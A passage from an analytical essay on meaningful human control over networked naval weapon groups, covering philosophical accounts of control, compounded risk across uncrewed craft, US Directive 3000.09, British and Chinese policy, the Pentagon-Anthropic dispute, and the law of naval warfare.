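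A search for surface vessels that lasts for hours is different. A merchant ship at 15 knots crosses a box 20 km wide in about 43 minutes, so an hour after approval the box may contain an entirely different set of ships. An uncrewed craft free to roam at 20 knots can reach any point within 37 km after one hour and within 222 km after six, so the area the commander has to know about grows from about 4,300 to 155,000 square kilometres. Moyes grants that a large area of sea may be easier to understand than a smaller area of land. That is true of open ocean but much less so of a busy strait.

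### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to supply the theory of such control that policymakers lacked. They started from work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may lack this control, because they see good reason to go out and help a person in the street but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat machines as part of the process through which people act, and derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

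The first condition is tracking. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices separate a person from the result. The test comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued that people know something only if they would have believed otherwise had the facts been different. For a group of warships, it might read:

- if the contact were a missile, the group would engage it;
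- if the contact were an airliner, the group would hold its fire.

Both statements have to hold across a wide range of circumstances. The paper describes an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It correctly classified the pictures it received, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. A network that labels every descending aircraft without an IFF reply as hostile has the same fault, because it would mislabel a descending airliner with a dead transponder.

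The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person among the designers and users who understands what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may justifiably hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be at a console. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

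Since neither condition requires a person to be directly involved in firing, both suit a networked group better than requiring a person to approve each attack. One of the paper's examples is a small collective decision. Collision-avoidance equipment on two aircraft coordinates their manoeuvres, and the pilots normally obey it in an emergency. A pilot may override it, for instance when the other pilot has obviously done so. Human control looks plausible in this case, where only two machines take part and everyone on both aircraft wants the same outcome, but a naval group has more machines and faces an enemy.

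Mecacci, Calvert and Santoni de Sio (2023), in *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control*, applied the theory to city streets, where automated cars meet human drivers, cyclists and pedestrians. They argue that people can control a whole system even while they are doing nothing, if the system responds to their reasons and they meet the tracing condition. Some reasons are close to the action, such as wanting to take a particular route, and others are more distant, such as wanting to get home. The naval equivalents might be wanting to fire one interceptor and wanting to protect the carrier. A distant reason leaves the machines more freedom without necessarily reducing anyone's control.

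The traffic case is a poor guide to naval groups in two respects. In a city, a public authority makes one set of traffic rules for everybody, whereas ships from several navies may operate under different rules of engagement. If the group commander wants to fire and the frigate's captain wants to hold fire, the group cannot follow both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons should count, so a navy would have to settle that itself. Mecacci and colleagues also mention pedestrians who step into the road on purpose because they have learned that automated cars always brake. An enemy would look for similar patterns in the group's behaviour, and a group that follows its commander's intentions in exercises might not do so against an enemy that has studied it.

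The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) makes a more basic objection, pointing out that a thermostat doesn't respond to moral reasons but is still under its owner's control, even if it leaves the room too cold for a sick colleague. The owner has failed in a duty, but the thermostat has done what the owner set it to do. The objection works if the weapon itself has to respond to moral reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven include the human operators in the system, and allow designers to simplify the surroundings so that hard cases don't arise. Under their theory, people could therefore have meaningful control of a simple weapon in a setting where its simplicity does no harm.

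### Control spread across the targeting process

Merel Ekelhof, who has studied how armed forces choose targets, thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article for the International Committee of the Red Cross, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound on a cloudy, rainy night. Staff have already chosen the target, checked that it is lawful and estimated the harm to civilians. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies to within range and releases a satellite-guided bomb when the aircraft's computer suggests doing so. The pilot typically does not see the compound, gather intelligence or do any legal analysis.

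This is a routine mission in a crewed aircraft, yet it is uncomfortably close to pressing a button when a light comes on. Ekelhof concludes that many people exercise control at different stages, and that it is better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole controls the critical decisions. Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes a similar point with an imagined strike that kills six noncombatants. In that scenario, the public asks only about the operator and overlooks the designers and the planner who allowed an autonomous weapon into the area. Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation* calls the operator a "latecomer" who can influence only what the design leaves open.

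Ekelhof's example differs from missile defence because the staff approved that particular compound before take-off, whereas nobody can approve an engagement with a particular missile before the enemy has launched it. A naval staff can settle more general matters in advance: the rules in the combat system, the list of ships to protect, and the conditions for automatic fire. The staff therefore control which kinds of object the group may engage, but they control the choice of any one object only indirectly.

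The handovers also differ. The F-16 pilot receives a target description and a damage estimate that people have checked, and could query them. In a networked group, the last handovers may take place between machines after the last human check. The uncrewed vessel sends a track, software on the destroyer assigns the shot, and the frigate's launcher fires. Although people have shaped every stage, nobody has checked this particular result. Ekelhof's account describes this arrangement well but does not settle whether it includes enough human control. Ekelhof accepts that the idea of meaningful human control could still help to decide how much is enough, although the later article *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* says it is not the only or best approach.

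### From controlled parts to a controlled group

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed early in the debate that people who used the phrase "meaningful human control" often didn't say what humans were supposed to control. It might be weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. For a group of systems, it might also be what the systems do together, since people may control each system without controlling their combined behaviour.

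Human control of a group of systems requires somebody, or some people acting together, to understand and direct the combined result. Having a person in control of each system does not ensure this, because ten systems could have ten different controllers who know nothing about each other's machines. Separate control may still be enough if the systems don't affect one another, as with two destroyers 500 km apart that share no data.

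Some properties do carry over from individual ships to the group. If no ship ever fires outside a certain area, the group never does either, however the machines divide the work. The same is true of a ban on firing at anything slower than a certain speed. This works because both limits apply to each shot separately, and the group's fire consists of individual shots.

Limits on risk do not carry over in the same way. Suppose six uncrewed craft examine one merchant ship, and each has a 2% chance of mistaking it for a warship. If their errors are independent and one identification is enough to start an attack, the chance of attacking the merchant ship is

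1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11%.

A navy that accepted a 2% risk from each craft would be accepting an 11% risk from the group. If at least two craft had to make the same mistake, the risk would fall to about 0.6%, but it would be 2% again if they all relied on the same faulty data. The navy cannot learn which of these figures applies by testing the craft one at a time.

Systems can also interact to produce behaviour that none of them would produce alone. Suppose an uncrewed vessel approaches unidentified boats to photograph them, and a frigate's software marks a boat as suspect if the gap between it and any vessel in the group is closing at more than 20 knots. A fishing boat heads towards the group at 8 knots. The uncrewed vessel turns towards it at 15 knots, the gap closes at 23 knots, and the software marks the boat as suspect. If suspect boats also get a faster inspection, the uncrewed vessel speeds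 up and the boat looks even more threatening. The officer responsible for each rule could explain and defend it. Someone who compared the two rules would easily find the error, but that may not be either officer's job.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of systems. Three systems form 3 pairs, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. If six craft each have four modes, testing every mode on every craft takes 24 tests, but the group has 4,096 combinations of modes.

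Swarms are an extreme case of this problem. UNIDIR (2020) defines a swarm as several robots that coordinate their actions towards a shared goal, and at the time it considered military swarms brittle and not yet operational. Verbruggen (2019), in *The Question of Swarms Control*, lists the difficulties of controlling one: the mental load on operators, the choice of interface, interrupted communications, and the inherent unpredictability of certain kinds of swarm. *The more than human biopolitics of swarming* reports a concern that interactions between swarms could set off events nobody intended and escalate a conflict.

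Unreliable communications alone can leave an operator with good control over each craft but poor control over the group, if control means being able to stop every craft in it. Suppose each craft has a 95% chance of receiving an order to stop in time, independently of the others. The chance that all of them receive it is about 74% for a group of six and 36% for a group of twenty.

The argument from unpredictability is weaker because its force depends on what is unpredictable. A swarm searching for mines may take routes that nobody could foresee and still cover the whole area reliably, so nobody needs to control the routes. Unpredictability becomes a serious objection when interactions within the swarm affect which object it attacks, or whether it attacks at all.

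### Many hands and machine-shaped choices

When many people contribute to a harm, each may have done or known too little to be held responsible for it. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how it can arise without bad intent. The programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training or experience. Nobody both understands the weapon and expects to be held responsible for its use, so nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

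A networked group could produce the same gap with more people involved. The engineers who wrote the uncrewed vessel's software know that it sometimes merges two aircraft into one track. The destroyer's crew write a rule that treats merged tracks like any others. The frigate's officer fires, believing that the destroyer has checked the target's identity. Each of them can say, with some justification, that someone else should have caught the error.

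A navy can formally close the responsibility gap by making one officer responsible for everything. But if that officer had no real chance to detect the error, the arrangement creates what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", in which a person takes the blame for a system they barely controlled. The tracing condition helps avoid this because it requires understanding as well as liability. To satisfy it for the group, a navy would need at least one person who understood how the ships' systems behave in combination and knew in advance that they would be held responsible for that behaviour.

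Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, doubts that the human contribution can be neatly separated from the machine's. Bode uses the term "distributed agency" to mean that the capacity to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and machines and does not belong wholly to either. Bode argues that working with a machine changes how people decide, whereas military planners tend to assume that people can do what they do best and leave the rest to machines. Time pressure, too much data and automation bias can all give the machine more influence over decisions. Networking adds to this effect because officers may deal with several linked platforms that in turn use the output of other linked decision aids.

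Suppose an officer on a frigate has to choose between firing at a contact and jamming its radar. Software on an uncrewed vessel has selected which detections to send, software on a destroyer has combined two of them into one track, and the frigate's planning program has ruled out a radio warning because it would take too long. The officer may choose carefully between the two remaining options, but an investigator would have to reconstruct what all three programs did to find out why a warning was not offered.

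Human staffs also filter what a commander sees, so Bode's argument depends on a difference between staffs and AI systems. One difference is that a commander can ask staff officers what they left out and why. Engineers could build software that lists the options it discarded, but an officer with five seconds to decide would have no time to read the list. The argument is strongest where a system doesn't show what it has discarded, or where the decision is very quick. Bode's paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how far the balance shifts in practice.

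Wood rejects talk of machine agency, because machines carry out processes and don't decide anything. Yet Wood shares much of Bode's worry about decision aids. People who simply defer to a recommendation are "offloading" their will to the machine, and seeing the machine's answer first can influence all their later thinking. Wood thinks humans have better control over a weapon that acts alone within well-chosen limits than over one whose operator always accepts the software's advice. On this view, approval mode may involve less human control than automatic fire under carefully written rules. Wood adds that not all decision aids have these effects on their users, and that training and design make a large difference.

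### Directing units out of sight

Commanders have always directed units they could not observe. A fleet commander who sends a frigate over the horizon does not see what its captain sees, and may hear nothing for hours if the ship keeps radio silence, but few people would say that the commander has lost meaningful control. Just Security makes the same point about a fighter pilot who has seconds to fire at an aircraft beyond visual range, and who has meaningful control without seeing the target. In *Commanding the Swarm*, Scharre (2015) expected people to command uncrewed vehicles at the mission level, so that one person could direct several at once. He expected large swarms to require more fundamental changes in command.

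This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that control requires constant observation, but it is less convincing about machines. Unlike an uncrewed craft, a captain can notice that the situation is not the one the commander had in mind, refuse an unlawful order, and stand trial for obeying it. Delegating to a machine may therefore remove the human judgement that delegating to a captain only moves to another ship. Article 36 makes the related legal point that the law of war addresses people, and that a machine can only carry out a process whose results a commander has anticipated.

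The comparison with older command is therefore strongest when every armed ship in the group has a crew. It weakens as uncrewed vessels take over more of the shooting. It also weakens if every captain relies on the same shared tracks, because the commander then loses the independent view of events that a captain on the spot used to provide.

### Limits on area, time and target

Commanders also use weapons that they cannot observe or recall, such as anti-tank mines, long-range artillery and missiles that need no guidance after launch. Wood argues that people control such weapons through the limits they set beforehand. Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibration but cannot tell a tank from a bulldozer. A competent user keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or uses it at night when farmers are not working. Such a weapon extends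 the user's will even if nobody can intervene after launch. Wood assumes that users act in good faith, and excludes systems that continue to learn in the field.

This reply is stronger for a group of ships than it first appears, because a limit on where and at what each weapon may fire also limits the whole group, as shown above, whichever machine picks the target. Suppose the commander permits automatic fire for the next 30 minutes, within the distance, height and speed limits in the earlier example of a doctrine statement. Those limits rule out firing on airliners, but not on a friendly fighter flying low and fast. The commander can know this without following how the machines share out the targets.

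The method has three weaknesses when applied to a group. Each weapon relies on the network's tracks to apply its limit, so if the network has the wrong position or speed for an aircraft, the weapon may break the limit even when it is working correctly. Limits on single shots also don't cap the group's total risk, as with the six craft and the merchant ship. Finally, Wood's argument concerns one user who knows one system's weaknesses. If several crews set limits for a shared network, each crew may know its own ship's weaknesses without knowing how they combine with those of the other ships.

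Roorda, a researcher, argued that autonomous weapons would remain under control if commanders followed NATO's existing targeting procedures. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agreed that the controller need not be close to the weapon in space or time, but objected that a procedure can oblige commanders to understand a weapon without ensuring that they do. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes its range and accuracy, the civilians nearby, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators have been trained. The commander of a group of systems would have to consider all this for each system, and then how the systems affect each other.

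### Too strict or too loose

Wood calls the strictest versions of meaningful human control "bans in disguise". If a person must control every attack, no weapon that selects and attacks targets without supervision could meet the requirement. Wood adds that the requirement would outlaw anti-missile systems that navies have used for decades.

The campaigners' own texts support part of this charge. Wood quotes Human Rights Watch as saying that people should control "individual attacks, not simply overall operations", and that only a ban can guarantee this. But the campaigners did not disguise their aim, as Wood partly acknowledges. Article 36 had openly called for a ban since 2012, and its first paper on the subject presented the prohibition as a consequence of requiring control. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), by Human Rights Watch and the Harvard law clinic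 IHRC, defines fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets "without meaningful human control". A ban based on that definition would cover weapons that lack such control, so its scope would depend on how much control counts as meaningful. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* likewise distinguishes the requirement from calls for a pre-emptive ban.

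Wood's charge about anti-missile systems is weaker. In 2013 Article 36 acknowledged that ships already carried such systems, and recorded the argument that operators could use them lawfully if they understood the sensors and controlled where and for how long the systems ran. It complained that British doctrine gave no guidance on how to set those limits. In its 2016 paper, it allowed one attack to include several targets. Wood would be right if each intercepted missile were a separate attack, but Moyes does not use "attack" that way. It is unclear whether switching a gun to automatic counts as the "positive action" that Article 36 requires.

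The opposite complaint is that almost anything satisfies loose versions of the requirement, and Wood's account is open to it. According to Wood, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of the weapon but is using it with gross negligence, so other rules have to forbid the reckless use. This position is consistent, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly accept that a deliberate, unlawful attack can satisfy both of their conditions. But it means that a government's promise of meaningful human control gives the public little reassurance. Ekelhof's account has a related problem, since somebody will have set the objectives in any military operation. Article 36 anticipated this in 2013, when it wrote that nobody would ever use an autonomous weapon without setting some parameters, and that setting them was not enough.

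*Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, an article from October 2025, notes that merely having a person present does not guarantee effective control when the systems operate at a pace and scale far beyond human abilities.

Moyes defended the vagueness of "meaningful" as an invitation to negotiate, and pointed out that "appropriate" or "sufficient" would be just as vague. Diplomats have since tried other wordings, but a navy buying a network needs something more definite, and can ask which realistic arrangements each account would rule out. In one possible arrangement, every crew understands its own ship's rules but nobody has tested the rules together. Article 36 would object that no one has the information to judge what the group will do. The tracing condition fails if nobody understands the combined system. Even Wood requires users to foresee the results reasonably well,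 and these crews could not. The three accounts disagree about whether a person has to approve each shot, but all three would give the navy a reason to test the group as a whole before arming it.

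## Military policies, the law of war at sea and the Geneva negotiations

Armed forces already have to test autonomous weapons before using them, but official rules mostly apply this testing to single weapon systems. In a networked group, it is hard to say where one weapon system ends and the next begins. An uncrewed vessel's radar, a destroyer's planning software and a frigate's launcher could count as three systems, as one, or as a weapon plus two pieces of equipment that the rules don't cover. American, British and Chinese policies don't fully settle this question.

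### Directive 3000.09 and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The American policy is the most detailed. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, replaced a version from 2012. Designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not use the phrase "meaningful human control". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, cites a US government paper from 2018 that called "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Judgement does not require manual control, because commanders can exercise it by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon.

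Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, therefore calls it a myth that the American policy requires a "human in the loop". A commander who settled a ship's doctrine statements before a raid could meet the standard without approving individual shots. This is close to Wood's view of control but far from Article 36's, which requires someone to make a judgement about each attack.

Other, more specific provisions require a weapon to complete its engagements within a period and an area that match the intentions of the commander and the operator. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator. This would constrain the uncrewed craft in the earlier example that are still searching six hours after approval, provided somebody had set a time limit at the start.

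Operators must also be able to tell which actions they have to take and which the system will take. The technologies and data sources behind the weapon must be transparent to the relevant personnel, who must be able to audit and explain them. This requirement is important to an officer firing on another ship's track. The Cooperative Engagement Capability partly meets it by listing the sensors that contributed to a track, but the directive sets no standard for how quickly an officer must be able to understand the list.

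### The senior review and the exemption for ship defence

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

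Before development, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they need evidence from tests and training that operators can exercise that judgement and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A later version needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially.

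Most automated ship defence is exempt from this review. The exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that attack only "materiel" targets (equipment, not people) and defend a crewed platform against time-critical or saturation attacks. A saturation attack uses too many missiles for the defence to handle one by one. The exemption expressly includes "networked defense". A similar exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels.

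Applied to the task group in the earlier examples, the directive's definitions appear to give these results:

| Use | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| An officer picks each target, and the weapons have no automatic firing mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The group fires automatically at missiles approaching the frigate, and an officer can stop it | Supervised defence of a crewed platform | No |
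| The group does the same to protect the uncrewed vessel | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
| An officer sends armed uncrewed craft against five particular enemy vessels | Semi-autonomous, because the officer chose a specific target group | No |
| An officer sends the craft to attack any vessel of an enemy class | Autonomous | Yes, unless waived |

The directive counts a particular flotilla, but not a type of ship, as a specific target group. If the five vessels scatter among merchant shipping, the craft remain semi-autonomous only while they can tell those five from similar ships. Once they attack anything that looks similar, they are choosing targets from a general class. The software could make this shift during a mission without anyone changing a setting, so the officials who classified the craft would have had to foresee it.

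The directive also classifies weapons by the modes they have, so a weapon's category does not change when the crew switches between approval mode and veto mode. A ship's defences that can fire automatically count as autonomous under it even while the crew approve every shot, and they avoid the senior review only because of what they are defending. The commanders of American operations must make sure that the same network has specific approval before anyone uses it to attack automatically.

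There are good reasons for exempting ship defence. Navies have used such systems for decades, an incoming missile has nobody aboard, and the ship's crew could die if the defence is too slow. The exemption removes only the senior review, so testing, training and legal review still apply. But the exemption depends on human supervision, which is weakest in the attacks it covers. By definition, the operator of a supervised weapon must be able to stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. Against the fast missile in the earlier example, an operator who learned that an airliner was nearby could switch off all automatic fire, but would have no time to assess each shot. The exemption is also limited to "materiel" targets, but that limit would not protect an airliner that the software had mistaken for a missile.

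### Does the directive cover a network?

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms or autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Read narrowly, it excludes an uncrewed vessel that carries only sensors and includes the frigate's launcher, but it is unclear whether it includes the destroyer's planning software. It could also be read more broadly, because it lists tracking targets, ranking them and timing the shot among the functions that a semi-autonomous weapon may perform.

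A CSIS proposal would put the wider reading into the next version by counting targeting software as an autonomous weapon system. Bondar and Mande point out that the current definition is already based on what a system can do, although people still apply it to the drone or the munition. Their change would cover planning software that orders a launch by itself, but not a decision aid whose user must approve each recommendation, even if the user rarely rejects one.

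The choice of reading also determines what the Pentagon has to test. The directive calls for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", and may require new tests when engineers add an operating state or change how a system moves between states. In the earlier example of six craft with four modes each, a single craft can change mode in 12 ways. The group can do so in about 74,000 ways, because each of the six craft can switch to three other modes from any of the group's 4,096 combinations. A programme could test all 12 changes and report that the craft had passed, but it could not test all 74,000 at sea. A test of the group would therefore have to rely on simulation, which the directive encourages, and on selecting the combinations most likely to cause trouble.

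### How far the Pentagon applies its own rules

The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a significant loophole, and noted that a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the review. That could mean that the United States had built nothing in the reviewed category, or that officials were generous in deciding which weapons were exempt. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has said little about how it applies the directive to specific weapons. The 2023 revision made the directive longer, but Breaking Defense described it as adding clarifications, a flowchart and a working group, with no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

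Congress has since required the department to report every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and a law for fiscal year 2026 requires it to notify Congress of any waiver. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covered an October report by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office. Officials acknowledged that the department's AI projects, some of them target-recognition weapons, do not always closely follow its AI guidelines. Those guidelines are broader than Directive 3000.09, so the finding does not show that any weapon skipped a required review.

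The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews afterwards. Just Security still described the update as pending in July. As of December 2026, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it, so the January 2023 provisions are the best guide to American policy but may be out of date.

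The memorandum asks officials to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to keep AI systems controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Over a long campaign, a staff could take corrective action by changing the rules after a bad result, but this offers little protection to an airliner once the interceptor is in flight.

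In a letter a week after the signing, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or targeting recommendations. He also warned that adversaries might manipulate hastily fielded systems to provoke accidents, because an accident could lead to American forces losing access to foreign bases. Networked ships are exposed to this danger because false data fed to one ship can reach all the others.

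### The dispute with Anthropic

The United States has also had to decide whether the companies that supply AI may limit its military use. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon moved in January 2026 to make suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

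On 27 February, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and to bar defence contractors from working with it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) records. Anthropic's terms were stricter than American policy, which allows fully autonomous weapons if they pass review.

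NSPM-11 later turned the government's position into a general rule that no company may have the power to disable or degrade an AI system that American forces depend on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is easy to defend in combat, because a supplier who switched off the planning software during a raid would take control away from everyone in the group. A limit agreed before delivery is less disruptive, since a crew can plan around it as they would around the range of a missile.

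The dispute also affects who understands the software. The people who built a model often know its weaknesses best, and the tracing condition requires that knowledge to reach somebody who will answer for the model's use. A navy that refuses to let suppliers restrict a model still has to learn the model's weaknesses, either from the suppliers by contract or through its own tests.

### Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement"

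The British government's June 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can mean supervising the weapon in real time or controlling it through limits set beforehand. The policy is looser than the minister's 2013 promise because it allows human involvement to end before the attack begins. "Involvement" is also weaker than "control", since a person can take part in a decision without being able to change it.

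For a British frigate with Phalanx, the captain's decision to switch the gun to automatic in a chosen sector for a limited time would probably be enough human involvement. It is harder to say what would be enough for a joint plan covering several ships. The standard depends on the context, which the Ministry of Defence judges.

The ministry's internal directive on AI is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), version 1.1 of which dates from November 2024. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, gives the directive's formula as "appropriate human oversight" and presents it alongside the American formula. JSP 936 applies to AI throughout defence, not only in weapons, so it covers a decision aid that recommends an interceptor even if a person has to fire it. Parts of the ministry must name a senior officer responsible for the proper use of AI, and project teams must assess the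 ethical risks of what they build.

It therefore covers more than Directive 3000.09 does, but assessing the uncrewed vessel's tracking software and the destroyer's planner separately could still miss a danger that arises only when the two work together.

In an allied group, an American destroyer might compute a plan that a British frigate partly carries out. The US Navy would then apply a standard of human judgement, and the Royal Navy one of human involvement or oversight. These standards are loose enough not to contradict each other, but each navy decides for itself what is appropriate, so the two could disagree over the same shot.

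### China's position and the talks with the United States

Since 2018, China's delegates in Geneva have supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but they define these weapons narrowly, by five features. The weapon is lethal, acts without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately, and learns from its surroundings in ways that go beyond what people expect. In a 2022 working paper, China called such weapons unacceptable but treated autonomous weapons as acceptable if they stay under human control and people can suspend them at any time.

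Hardly any naval system has all five features. A network with a working stop command would fall outside the ban, even if nobody could use the command in time. The conditions for an acceptable weapon are much more demanding if read literally. As the earlier calculation showed, nobody could be sure of suspending a whole group of craft when communications are unreliable. The Chinese wording fits a single weapon more easily than a network, and it does not obviously apply to a decision aid, since a person still orders the attack.

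President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Afterwards the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported his remark but found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. According to the journalist Catherine Thorbecke, writing in December, China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Even if both accounts are accurate, they describe different commitments, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it.

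### Distinction and precaution when ships share an attack

These policies operate within the law of armed conflict, whose most relevant duties here are distinction and precaution. Distinction requires commanders to attack only military objectives. Merchant ships and airliners are protected unless they become military objectives, for example by carrying troops. Precaution requires people to do what is feasible to verify a target and limit harm to civilians.

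The main treaty is the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Britain and China are parties to it. The United States is not, though it accepts the basic duties of distinction and precaution. These duties also apply to firing in self-defence, because the protocol defines attacks as acts of violence "whether in offence or in defence". The protocol's detailed rules deal mostly with harm to civilians on land, and for operations at sea it requires "all reasonable precautions". The San Remo Manual, which legal and naval experts completed in 1994, restates the law of naval warfare more fully. It is not binding but is a standard reference.

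The manual places the duty of precaution on "those who plan, decide upon or execute an attack". This wording suits a group of ships because it covers more people than the officer who fires. Suppose the uncrewed vessel detects a low contact, software on the destroyer assigns it to the frigate, and the frigate fires. An officer on the destroyer who approved the assignment has decided on an attack. The frigate's captain has executed it and, if free to refuse, has also taken part in the decision. The officers who wrote the rules for automatic fire have arguably planned it. The software has no legal duties, so the people in charge are answerable for anything the machines pass to each other without a human check.

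The law requires only what is feasible, which depends on the time and information available, and a network changes both. Forty years ago, a captain could not have known that a destroyer over the horizon had received a reply from an airliner's transponder. On a modern network that information may be on the next display, so a failure to look is harder to excuse. Still, a captain with five seconds to decide may have to trust the shared track.

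In that case, people must fulfil the duty mostly in the hours and days beforehand, when they can check the alignment of the radars, test the rules for automatic fire and find out where airliners will be. The San Remo Manual recommends procedures that keep commanders of warships continuously informed of civil air routes, flight plans and transponder codes. If a group had made no such arrangements, its commander could not easily plead lack of time when the contact appeared.

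Reliance on other ships is a weak point. A captain can reasonably act on information from an ally or a sister ship without repeating all the work behind it. But the problem of many hands can arise too, if each officer assumes that someone else has verified the contact. Legal responsibility generally depends on what a person knew or should have known, so an inquiry might find each assumption reasonable and clear everyone, even though the group as a whole took very little care.

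People must also cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective. In a network, the person who realises this may not be aboard the ship about to fire. The "not at this target" command described earlier therefore matters legally, because without it people have no dependable way to call off a group's unlawful attack.

Additional Protocol I also requires governments to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would be unlawful. This requirement is in Article 36, which gave the campaign group its name. A network that changes how ships choose targets could count as a new method even if every radar and missile in it is old, and governments would then have to review the combination. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review when the Pentagon buys or modifies an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon system, but connecting two approved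 systems might not look like a modification of either.

### When is an uncrewed vessel a warship?

Article 29 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries the external marks of its nationality, is under the command of a commissioned officer, and is "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". The United States has not joined the convention, but a 1958 treaty binds it to a nearly identical definition.

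The definition of a warship comes from efforts to suppress privateers, the privately owned ships that governments once licensed to attack enemy trade. European powers abolished privateering in 1856, and a 1907 convention set similar conditions for converting merchant ships into warships. Governments wanted to be sure that any ship using force had a commander who answered to a state. On the traditional view, only warships may attack or capture other ships at sea, so a vessel that does not meet the definition may have no right to attack.

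Lawyers disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be "manned by a crew". On a strict reading, the phrase means people on the ship, since the drafters can hardly have imagined anything else. On a looser reading, the requirement is meant to ensure discipline and accountability, and a remote crew under a commissioned officer can provide both. The US Navy's legal handbook takes the looser view. Some lawyers avoid the problem by treating a small uncrewed vessel as equipment of the warship that controls it, much like a torpedo. This argument is weaker for a large vessel that sails independently for weeks.

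When the uncrewed vessel detects the target and the frigate fires, the disagreement has little effect on the legality of the shot, because the frigate is plainly a warship. The case of the jammed launcher is harder if the launcher is the frigate's and the uncrewed vessel carries interceptors. The software then assigns the target, for purely tactical reasons, to a vessel whose right to attack is in dispute. A navy that took the strict view could forbid the software to assign targets to uncrewed vessels, but the group would lose the use of those interceptors.

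It may also be difficult to identify who commands the vessel. Suppose a lieutenant ashore is formally its commander, sailors on the destroyer operate its sensors, and software on the frigate assigns its interceptors. The lieutenant may satisfy the definition without influencing what the vessel shoots at. The definition exists to ensure that someone is accountable for the ship's use of force, so a navy that took it seriously would at least let the lieutenant refuse a shot.

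### The Geneva draft and the Review Conference

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A group of government experts took over the work in 2017. The group decides by consensus, so any of the 128 states parties can block a decision.

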